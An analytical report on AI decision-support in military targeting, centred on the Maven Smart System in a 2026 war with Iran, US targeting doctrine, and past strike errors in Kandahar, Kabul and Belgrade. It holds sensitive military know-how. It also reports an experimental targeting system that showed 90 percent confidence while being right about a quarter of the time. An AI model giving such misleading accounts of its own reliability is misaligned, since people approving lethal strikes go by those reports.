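# AI targeting systems and the reliability of the strike coordinates they produce under time pressure

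## Targets, coordinates and the steps before a strike

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, ranking the targets and matching each one to a weapon or other means. Large staffs of intelligence analysts, planners and lawyers have traditionally done this work. Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to search satellite images, drone video and other intelligence for possible targets, and to locate and rank them. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of one AI platform, Maven Smart System. That is ten times what was possible before the platform existed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. At that pace, it matters a great deal whether each proposed target is what the staff believe it to be, and whether they have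 time to check.

### What a coordinate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US forces' published doctrine on targeting, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for action. A building, for example, becomes a target because of what the enemy does with it. Targets may also be people, equipment, organisations or something virtual. The 2021 edition of NATO's doctrine defines a target more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use some capability. The United States entered a formal reservation because its own definition is narrower.

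A target nomination is an unapproved proposal to attack a particular object or person. An analyst or software can produce one. A strike coordinate is the position at which a crew aims a weapon, usually a latitude, longitude and height. US forces have a strict standard for these, the "joint desired point of impact", which is a coded, three-dimensional aimpoint that a certified analyst has measured.

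A guided bomb needs only a location, but whoever puts a coordinate on a strike list also claims that the site is, for example, a missile store or a headquarters, that it is still one today, and that it is not a clinic. If that claim is wrong, the strike is a mistake even when the coordinate is accurate to the metre. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish a target's physical characteristics, such as location, size and appearance, from its functional characteristics, which include what the site does and whether it is still doing it. Sensors can generally detect physical characteristics, but functional ones are "often difficult to discern", and analysts have to infer them from known facts.

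### One warehouse, six phases

In a hypothetical case, US analysts believe a warehouse on the edge of a port town holds anti-ship missiles. Under the 2018 doctrine, the warehouse goes through a joint targeting cycle of six phases, which may overlap or repeat.

The cycle starts when the joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation, sets objectives, such as keeping a strait open to shipping. The commander also issues guidance on priorities, how to identify targets and who else may validate them.

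Most of the checking happens in the second phase, target development. Analysts start with the enemy's coastal missile force and break it down into its parts until they reach the warehouse. They open an electronic target folder for the warehouse under an identification number, then add imagery, a description of what the site does, legal notes and eventually aimpoints. Once the folder meets an intermediate standard, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets.

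Staffs develop strike targets largely from an authoritative target database, the official record of sites and their functions. The American one is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make it the national database for target lists, the text in target folders and the no-strike list, and it replicates across hundreds of nodes so that planners everywhere work from the same entries. If a warehouse's entry is out of date, every planner sees the same outdated entry, and one who checks the target list against the no-strike list is consulting the same database twice. The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a 2026 summary of reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

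In US practice, vetting is a check that the intelligence supporting a target is accurate. The national intelligence agencies carry it out, led by the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate. If the target were a warehouse thought to store missiles, they would ask whether it really does and whether civilians also use it. Vetting is optional, and the commander starts it for targets that seem at high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, since that would overload the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce analysts, but it means the agencies look for an error only after someone suspects one. The commander may also strike regardless of what they find.

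The doctrine is not quite consistent on whether vetting is optional. The rule leaves the choice to commanders, but other passages describe candidate targets as being validated "once vetted", which suggests that every target is vetted first. In practice, commanders may be stricter than the doctrine requires. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign, though this is the view of one unnamed person.

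In a separate check called validation, a board or similar body confirms that attacking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. The command's military lawyers review target selection for legal compliance. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on a certain type of munition. The board relies on the folder's description of the warehouse, so if that description is false, the board can apply the law correctly and still validate a target that is not what the folder says it is.

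Staff also have to consult the no-strike list, which names places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. The force's own intelligence directorate maintains it. Attacking a listed place is not always illegal; Germany's reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), an earlier edition of the alliance's doctrine, points out that some entries rest only on policy. A place's absence from the list is even weaker evidence that attacking it would be legal. A school that nobody has recognised as a school is not on the list but is still a civilian object.

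In their 230-page manual on target development standards, the Joint Chiefs warned in bold type that a lack of diligence at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions" (quoted in Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

In the third phase planners work out which weapon, and how many, would do the required damage to the warehouse. Trained and certified staff then estimate the likely harm to civilians and civilian property, under a policy set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) and its later editions. If the expected harm exceeds the limit for that theatre, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The estimate is not supposed to settle the matter alone, and it depends on the earlier work. If staff treat the warehouse as a military store when it has become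 a market, they can badly undercount the people inside.

In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or changes a ranked list of targets. Staff have merged into this list the validated targets that each part of the force wants struck in the coming period, and it is often longer than the available weapons can cover. The intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns at this point, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. Planners then assign aircraft or missiles and issue the orders.

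During execution, the fifth phase, the unit plans its mission in detail and staff check again whether the target still matters and whether they have located it accurately. If it becomes apparent that the warehouse is no longer a lawful military objective, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The last phase, assessment, follows the strike, so an error about the warehouse's function first discovered then is discovered too late to prevent the attack. Analysts judge the damage, the weapon's performance and any harm to civilians, recommend whether to strike again, and add their reports to the databases.

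### Planned targets and fleeting ones

The warehouse is a deliberate target, one that staff chose and prepared in advance, usually a fixed site on an existing list. A dynamic target is one that forces find, or decide to act on, too late for the planned process. Dynamic targets often move, as a missile launcher on a lorry does, but the doctrine defines them by timing. A known building that planners left off today's list therefore becomes a dynamic target if circumstances change and the commander wants it hit this afternoon.

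On paper, the military has plenty of time to check deliberate targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the normal process using accounts from former US military leaders. US Central Command keeps a target list for its region that has grown over decades and that military lawyers can scrutinize. Human reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems off, they commonly ask for a closer computer comparison of satellite images. Most of his sources are unnamed and they were describing usual practice, so their accounts are weaker evidence of what happens when a force is striking hundreds of sites a day.

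Crews and staff usually handle dynamic targets within the current 24-hour period of operations, but they may have far less time, such as ten minutes if a launcher is about to drive off. They follow a compressed sequence of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the fourth step, they validate the target, choose the weapon and estimate civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence as for planned targets but accept less detail. They note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete nearly the whole sequence with a "much abbreviated" approval process.

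A deliberate target can still be risky to strike, because it may stay on a list for years without anyone rechecking it. The Decoder notes that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. A lorry that a drone crew has watched for an hour may have had more recent scrutiny than a building that analysts described carefully a decade ago and nobody has revisited. In its reservation to NATO's 2016 doctrine, Italy took the view that only dynamic targets always require positive identification during the execution phase. This implies that an earlier identification may be enough for a deliberate target.

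### Software that advises and weapons that choose

An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to people. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself. Maven Smart System is a decision-support system. According to CSIS, its AI models mark possible targets on a live video feed. A user then reviews the labels, picks a target, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack.

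This distinction mattered in 2026, when Anthropic, whose language model Claude has been used inside Maven, refused to give up contract terms that restricted the model's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. Over the same months, the Pentagon was using Claude through Maven in the war with Iran, according to press reports cited by CSIS.

In practice, a decision-support system can lead to the same strikes as an autonomous weapon. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets during a shift and the officer on duty approves all of them. This is still decision support, because the officer could have refused. Yet the force attacks exactly the targets that an autonomous weapon running the same software would have attacked. If six of the 100 were wrong, having an officer on duty did nothing to protect the people at those six places.

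However, the approval rate alone does not prove that the officer was careless. If all 100 nominations had been correct, a careful reviewer and a careless one would have left identical records. They would differ in how they handled a bad nomination, which a log of approvals cannot show. Labeling the software advisory rather than autonomous therefore establishes who makes the decision, but not whether that person affects what gets hit. That depends on how the person works.

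### Why armies wanted the machines

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed. Satellite images added to the backlog. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Maxar sells imagery and has an incentive to exaggerate the volume, but even a tenth of that figure would be more than analysts could keep up with.

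The other complaint was that the data was scattered across systems that could not exchange it. Analysts carried printouts between terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the platform. In a 2026 interview, he estimated that his people had spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and 97 percent "just to get the damn data together". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, similarly described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

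In 2018, when no single tool covered the whole targeting cycle, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called for automating it "where possible". They also warned against relying on automation for targeting expertise, and thought it poorly suited to some steps, particularly those that depend on information that quickly goes out of date. They gave weather forecasts as an example. When one machine passes forecasts straight to another, a planner can make a risky decision on expired data without knowing whether any forecaster has looked at it.

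## How AI systems produce targets in large numbers

### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to the backlog of drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Drew Cukor, who ran it day to day, wanted a bigger product. He had in mind a kind of Google Earth for war, a digital map on which AI would plot coordinates and attach intelligence to them.

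Cukor first turned to Google. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* recounts that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work in 2018 and that the company let the contract lapse. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over soon afterwards and spent about six months on a pilot of what became Maven Smart System.

The early software was poor. In Somalia, one of the first places where US forces tried it, the algorithms processed each frame of video separately, so the marker around an object flickered on and off. They also marked nearly everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. The project then sent someone to work beside the analysts and tune the display, including whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob, which might hide a weapon on his shoulder. Opinion began to change when an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted.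 Even so, Manson calls the technology "extremely shonky for years after that".

By 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations, was using the platform. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, told officials that it would become a permanent programme in the Pentagon's budget. Estimates of the number of users differ. CSIS estimates about 80,000, based on a figure of 20,000 from May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. At the end of March 2026 Manson put the total at more than 25,000 accounts, which is hard to reconcile with Palantir's claim.

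### From sensor feed to order

Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile missile launcher beside a road. The image joins a large pool of data. US Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown since. The data include radar, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and documents. In Ukraine, the platform received an alert when a member of the public posted video of a missile explosion.

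Software puts all this on one live map that users share. Analysts no longer have to fetch the data, a task that Cukor estimated had taken nearly all of their time. Probasco (2024) adds in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the Army staffs who coordinate artillery and air strikes had previously lacked easy access to satellite images. A good part of Maven's speed comes from this ordinary data engineering, which requires little AI.

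Computer-vision models then scan the image and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a military object they have learned to recognise. They can also count the vehicles or people in a scene. Analysts who once searched image after image for a launcher now start with the objects the models have boxed.

A person looks at each box and confirms or rejects the label. CSIS describes this review as quick and straightforward. It is also essential because the models make many mistakes. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and the developers then adjusted it.

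Confirming a label is a much smaller job than vetting a target, especially if the target is a building, because an image may not show what the building is used for.

Next, the staff must narrow the confirmed objects to those that are lawful and valid to attack, and rank them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can have the system generate lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. That would save a lot of sorting, but the commander and the lawyers would still have to decide whether each entry is lawful.

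When the target is a launcher that may drive away, minutes matter most while staff choose a weapon. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could make the strike, and a user picks one. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that the platform also generates plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions.

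*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists collateral damage estimation among the tasks for which the platform has AI-enabled tools. RUSI does not explain how the work is now divided between the software and the certified staff who make those estimates.

The request then goes up the chain of command inside the platform to a commander, who approves or refuses it. If the commander approves, the order is sent digitally to the firing unit. Images of the damage later appear on the same screen. According to Klare, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

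People take part throughout the process, and RUSI is right to reject the idea that a machine turns raw data into approved targets by itself, but people now do a smaller share of the work. Manson told Hendrix that the platform's creators worked with a decision cycle in which humans acted at six points. With Maven, computers replace the human at three of those points and leave the human as a supervisor at a fourth. A commander still makes the final decision to strike. Manson gathered this information in 2023 and 2024, so it mostly describes the platform before it had the language model that US forces used in Iran.

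### What language models add

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a system trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and draft documents. According to the best-documented account, these models have fairly modest uses in Maven. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation, which describes tools for analysing uploaded documents, setting up assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and building small functions without writing code. Another tool helps staff search the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, a notoriously slow process.

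Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses. They can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns over time. For example, an analyst might ask in plain English which roads launchers have used this week and get an answer without opening every detection. Newsmax reports that this way of working has opened the platform to a far wider range of users. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that AI is speeding up the "find and fix" steps, which come before anyone authorises a strike.

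Palantir's demonstrations support the same conclusion. In 2023, the company illustrated planned features by showing an analyst questioning an assistant about the battlefield and receiving proposed courses of action. In March 2026, it published examples in which an assistant worked on detections from another company's software and from drone sensors. All of this evidence comes from the company that sells the tools and from a former official. It is reasonable evidence of what the tools can do, but it does not show what staff asked them to do during the war.

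Press reports go further. Military Times says that Claude ranks targets "semi-autonomously" and drafts a legal justification for each strike. It gives no source for either claim, and Klare gives none for his account of the ranked lists. Ranking is plausible, given the functions in Palantir's documentation. The legal drafting would be more serious if true, because a lawyer who receives a fluent argument for a strike may edit it instead of asking whether the strike is lawful. In CSIS's account of the documentation, the language model's only legal or policy role concerns sharing intelligence with allies.

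Military Times also cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. If both numbers are right, the coordinates for some of those targets, perhaps most, came from elsewhere, presumably existing target lists.

It is not certain which language model Maven was using. In early June 2026, CSIS wrote that Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language functions to date, and that it was unclear whether a rival's model would replace it after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Two weeks later, government lawyers filed a sworn statement in which Stanley said that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was already running in Maven for purposes that included targeting. As evidence of the efficiency Grok had made possible, he cited more than 2,000 munitions fired at 2,000 distinct targets in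 the first four days of the war.

C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) notes that Stanley did not explain how troops used Grok in combat. The wording in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* is that Maven "enabled" the strikes. Stanley was also supporting a motion to dismiss a lawsuit against the power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable. His statement is good evidence that Grok runs in Maven, but weak evidence that Grok found, ranked or located any of the 2,000 targets.

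### What the speed figures count

Before the war with Iran, much of the public evidence on Maven's speed came from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used since 2020 to refine the platform. Soldiers and developers work together in the exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. The developers revise the software in 90-day cycles. Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later US Central Command, judged progress by targeting efficiency.

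Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history. The result is impressive, but Probasco does not say by what measure the two cells performed equally, and she withholds details of the system because it is in operational use. The exercises also used practice targets, so no one could be killed by a mistaken identification.

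Two other exercise figures cover narrower steps. In December 2020 the corps needed 743 minutes to pass a target digitally to whoever would shoot at it, and by 2024 it needed less than a minute, according to MeriTalk. Those times do not include the work of establishing what the target was. After another early exercise, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, said decisions that might have taken five hours were now taking one, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. He also said accuracy had improved, though this was in a simulated fight.

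The remaining figures refer to quite different things, from data feeds to completed strikes.

| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 179 | Data sources feeding Central Command's platform in 2024 | Manson's reporting, in CSIS |
| About 20 people against more than 2,000 | Staff in a targeting cell, in exercises and in the 2003 war | Interviews and observation, Probasco |
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | An Army goal, Probasco |
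| 1,000 a day, rising to 5,000 | Targets the platform could "process" before and after it gained language models | Manson, in GZERO Media |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck on the first day in Iran | US military announcement, in Hendrix |
| 2,000 in four days | Distinct targets struck, with more than 2,000 munitions | Sworn statement, in C4ISRNET |
| 300 to 500 a day | Pace of strikes after three weeks | CSIS estimate, in Newsmax |
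| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | White House, in Klare |

The strike totals are reasonably consistent. A total of 13,000 targets over 38 days averages about 340 a day. If US forces hit roughly 1,000 targets on the first day and 2,000 in the first four, they averaged about 330 on each of the next three. The first day's total was therefore around three times the later daily average. One would expect this from a force that had spent a long time preparing its opening strikes, so the first day's total is a poor guide to how fast Maven can find new targets. Manson cautions that this total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

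CSIS does not explain how it reached its tenfold comparison with the years before Maven. In Manson's book, an anonymous official credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. CSIS may have taken its comparison from the same estimate. If so, it has applied a claim about processing targets to striking them, which also requires aircraft, crews and bombs.

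US forces carried out 300 to 500 strikes a day, hitting at most one in ten of the 5,000 targets that the platform could supposedly process. The published accounts do not define "process", and nobody has shown that the military used this full capacity, so the difference does not mean that staff rejected the other targets.

In a television interview that Democracy Now! replayed, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war. In the war with Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

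This claim comes from a vendor praising his own product, and he offered no evidence in the interview. His figure for 2003 is also far below Probasco's 2,000 staff, perhaps because he was counting the planners of a prepared target list and she was counting the cell that pursued fleeting targets. The claim is alarming if taken literally, because someone who worked twelve hours a day for all fourteen days would have had about five minutes for each target.

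### Checking becomes the slow step

When software finds targets ten times faster, analysts have ten times as much checking to do, however long each check takes. If a proper check takes an assumed half hour to open recent images, compare the database entry and look for signs of civilians, 100 nominations a day require 50 hours of work, or seven analysts on eight-hour shifts. At 1,000 nominations a day, the work requires 63 analysts, and at 5,000 it requires 313. A cell of 20 people checking all 5,000 in one shift would have less than two minutes for each.

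A commander can respond by adding checkers, checking less or striking fewer targets. Adding checkers conflicts with Maven's main advertised benefit, which is that it needs fewer people. If a cell shrinks from 2,000 people to 20, many of those who leave were moving data between systems, and losing that work does no harm. But others may have been the ones who would have noticed that something was wrong.

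If a cell of 20 people met the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time. Dismissals count toward the goal, and an analyst can dismiss an obvious mistake in a few seconds. That leaves more time for doubtful cases, provided the staff can identify them.

Maven can also speed up checking. An analyst checking a building can call up radar, imagery and documents on one screen, and a language model could search old reports for anything that contradicts the nomination. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but it cites no measurement of rigour. Some checks cannot go much faster, such as watching a building for a day to learn who goes in and out.

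Language models also make checking harder. Stanley said that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens, the fragments of text that such models read and write, on the top-secret network each day, which he equated with up to six million pages. No staff could read that much, so a checker has to open a sample of the sources or trust the model's description of them.

Manson told GZERO Media that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. She described an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, came round to it, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is a second-hand account of one soldier's experience, and it cannot establish how staffs worked during the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools sift data in seconds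 so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

To judge between these accounts, outsiders would need to know how long staff spend on each decision and how many sources they use to corroborate each target. Manson told Hendrix that this would take "a huge amount of transparency from the military". RUSI also finds the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear.

Finding targets, rather than checking them, can still be the slow step. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are under camouflage. His company's drones differ from Maven in that they carry their own targeting software and wait for an operator's command to strike, but both systems have difficulty finding a hidden enemy.

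US support for Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion was closer to Maven's work in Iran. American staff passed on what they called "points of interest", a term they chose to avoid the appearance that the United States was directly taking part in the war. In one case, Manson told Democracy Now!, they identified a Russian mobile missile launcher and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. The Ukrainians still had to decide whether to attack. Humans also decided whether to attack the people and buildings in Gaza that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems nominated as targets.

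Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting suits massive offensives against uncamouflaged targets. Military Times suggests that Iran's fixed military installations may fit this description. A naval base is easy to find in a satellite image, but it takes longer to work out which buildings in and around it the navy still uses, and a faster detector does not help with that.

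## Four ways a strike coordinate can be wrong

The warehouse in the port town can illustrate four errors. In a position error, the coordinate doesn't match the warehouse's location, and the bomb lands on the building next door. In an identity error, the bomb hits the warehouse, but the building has only held fishing nets. In a currency error, the warehouse held missiles until the navy moved them out last spring. In a surroundings error, the missiles are there and the warehouse is a lawful target, but nobody noticed the family living in the caretaker's flat.

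Better measurement corrects only the position error. An analyst who locates the centre of the warehouse roof to within a metre still doesn't know whether the crates hold missiles or nets, when anyone last checked the site, or who sleeps in the flat.

### Position

Target location error is the distance between the point a sensor reports and the target's true location. It varies between measurements, so armed forces describe it with a radius. The 90 percent circular error is the radius of a circle around the target that contains 90 percent of the measured points. Some specifications instead give the radius that contains only half of the points, which makes the same sensor look almost twice as accurate.

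Suppose a drone camera has a 90 percent circular error of 10 metres, meaning that 90 percent of its points fall within 10 metres of the target. The usual assumption in the encyclopedia article *Circular Error Probability* is that east-west and north-south errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. The chance that a point falls within r metres of the target is then 1 − 0.1^(r²/100), so about 50 percent of points fall within 5.5 metres and 99 percent within 14 metres. An analyst with a single coordinate cannot tell whether it is one of the more accurate ones.

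A coordinate can also be wrong in height. If a bomb descends at 45 degrees and its coordinate is 10 metres too high, it passes through that point in mid-air and lands 10 metres beyond the target. *Target Location Error 90* (Wood, 2016), an illustration from the US Army's Fort Sill, shows the 90 percent region in three dimensions.

The weapon also adds a guidance error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a location error of 30 metres and a guidance error of 5 metres give a total of about 30.4 metres. Cutting the guidance error to 1 metre reduces the total only to about 30.0 metres, which hardly justifies the cost. The Defense Science Board's *Integrated Fire Support* (2004), a report by a Pentagon advisory panel, accordingly called for sensors whose location error was comparable to the guidance error of precision weapons.

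All these figures describe the scatter of a working sensor used correctly. They leave out blunders, which can be far larger. In December 2001, north of Kandahar in Afghanistan, an Air Force controller used a handheld GPS receiver to locate a Taliban outpost. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) recounts that he first calculated the position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy F-18s, then recalculated it in decimal degrees for the Air Force. The battery was low, so he replaced it. The receiver displayed its own position when it restarted, and he passed that on as the target.

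A B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on the American command post, killing three Special Forces soldiers and injuring 20, according to *Friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002), a press report. The bomb also killed Afghans and almost killed Hamid Karzai, soon to be the country's interim leader, as the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* describes. The battery explanation came from an unnamed defence official, so it is weaker evidence than the on-the-record accounts of the other three strikes below. If it is right, the receiver and the bomb both worked as designed, and the coordinate, though perhaps accurate to a few metres, was the controller's own position rather than the target's.

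A computer could have caught this by comparing the aimpoint with the positions of friendly troops and rejecting it if it was too close. This check doesn't require AI, but it does require a reliable record of where the troops are, which the Defense Science Board was still asking for in 2004. Such a record doesn't include civilians, so to protect them, someone has to look at a current image of the point and confirm that it shows the object the controller described.

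Software can prevent some of these blunders. When Maven passes a target digitally from the analyst to the firing unit, nobody has to retype the coordinate or convert it by hand. Software can also locate an object by matching a drone's picture to reference images with known positions, but it may match the picture to the wrong place. In open desert or among rows of identical houses, it can return a coordinate with many decimal places for a spot that only looks similar. An analyst can catch this error by measuring the point again in an image from a different sensor.

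### Identity

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and hit it. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

U.S. Central Command (2021) published a transcript of the briefing in which its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, explained the mistake. Three days before the drone strike, an attack at Kabul airport had killed 13 American troops. In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence, some of them conflicting, about further attacks. A white Corolla came up repeatedly. As many as six drones were watching a compound linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State when a white Corolla arrived and its occupants collected a bag.

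The strike cell, the team running the operation, followed the car for about eight hours. The car stopped at a compound that turned out to house an aid organisation's office, and the men later unloaded bags and jugs there. At about that time, a report arrived that a militant leader was dropping off supplies in the city. In the afternoon the team watched men load what it took to be explosives into the boot. The car then backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and two minutes later the missile struck.

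Some of the intelligence was good. Less than a day later, militants fired rockets at the airport from the compound where the surveillance had begun. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, told reporters that the error was inferring that the intelligence referred to "that house and that car", Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The team then read ordinary behaviour as support for that inference. For example, they saw the men exchange a computer bag, and the airport attack had involved a computer bag.

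Driving can mislead observers in the same way. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, notes that the team also used Ahmadi's driving habits to judge whether he was a militant. It cites an earlier strike, in May 2017 during the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, that US forces justified by a vehicle's speed. Officials who reviewed the footage afterwards quickly identified the two dead as children.

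McKenzie insisted that Kabul "was not a rushed strike", but he also said his forces had lacked the time to study the "pattern of life", the daily routine around a target. Both statements can be true. Eight hours is a long time to watch a car, but observers who already believe it belongs to a bomber have more ordinary errands to misread the longer they watch. The observers in Kabul needed evidence that could distinguish a bomber from an innocent driver, such as the name of the organisation whose office the driver kept visiting.

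Said's review recommended putting someone in the strike cell to question its conclusions, or "red-team" them, according to Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021). That person would point out that the activity on screen "could also be very benign", as Said put it in Air Force Times' article of the same title. The support teams operating the drones could also have offered more context, but they could reach the strike cell only through a secure chat. The full report is classified, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), so outsiders cannot check whether the strike cell had contrary evidence and set it aside.

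AI could help prevent an identity error like this one. Software that tracked cars across the city could have counted the white Corollas on the road that day. If there were many, a match on colour and model would have been almost no evidence that this was the right car. AI could also have looked up the names of the buildings where the car stopped.

Software that links intercepted messages to vehicles makes the same kind of inference as the strike cell, and can make it thousands of times. If the software joins a report about one Corolla to the track of another, the user may see only a line on a map, with no sign of how weak the link is. Before accepting the link, an analyst has to open both records and check what connects them besides the colour and model.

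Software can also misclassify the object, especially in terrain unlike its training images. A detector trained to recognise missile launchers in one country may mistake a water tanker for one in another, and its confidence score may not reveal the error. Military Times reports that in 2021 an experimental Air Force system was right about 25 percent of the time while showing 90 percent confidence. The general who described it blamed the training data. A reviewer who knows the region's ordinary vehicles would catch many such mistakes, but not a bad link between records, because the reviewer would correctly confirm that the car is a Corolla even if the record linked to it is the wrong one.

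### Currency

An identification can be correct when an analyst records it and become false later if the site changes and no one updates the file. According to preliminary findings reported by Military Times, this happened before the February 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade fits less well, because the embassy was never the intended target, but it shows how an out-of-date database can fail to catch another error.

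During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the CIA nominated as a target the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), testimony by CIA director George Tenet, explains how the Chinese embassy was bombed instead. The agency had a street address for the headquarters but no coordinates. An officer tried to locate the address on three maps, none of which showed the headquarters or the embassy's correct location. He used land-navigation techniques that give only an approximate position and are unsuitable for aiming bombs, and he picked the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

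A sensor with a 10-metre error would almost never miss by 300 metres by chance. This was a blunder in position that led directly to an identity error, because everyone who handled the file now believed the embassy was the supply headquarters. The CIA reviewed the nomination in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file carried no warning, so military reviewers assumed the location was sound.

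The reviewers checked for protected sites nearby, but every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, and one 1997 report gave the correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Tenet explained that the databases existed to "catalog targets not non-targets", and staff gave their upkeep low priority. The reviewers also compared the file's coordinates with a database entry, but an analyst had made that entry from the same information, so the two were bound to agree.

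One intelligence officer, who had come across the nomination by chance, doubted the location because he remembered that the headquarters was a block away. Three days before the strike he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information supporting his view. He left for training before passing it on, unaware that the building was on the target list. When he returned on 7 May, he learned it was due to be bombed that night. He raised his concern again, but the aircraft was already on its way, and the staff in Europe understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate.

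Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reports that Beijing did not accept the American explanation. That explanation comes from the agency that made the mistake, but an agency trying to protect itself would hardly invent so many embarrassing details. The deputy defense secretary's testimony, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999), confirms the main points. Hamre thought senior officers would have questioned the location if the file had described how the analyst found it. He suggested that future files include the method, with stricter standards for city office buildings than for large, distinctive sites such as oil refineries.

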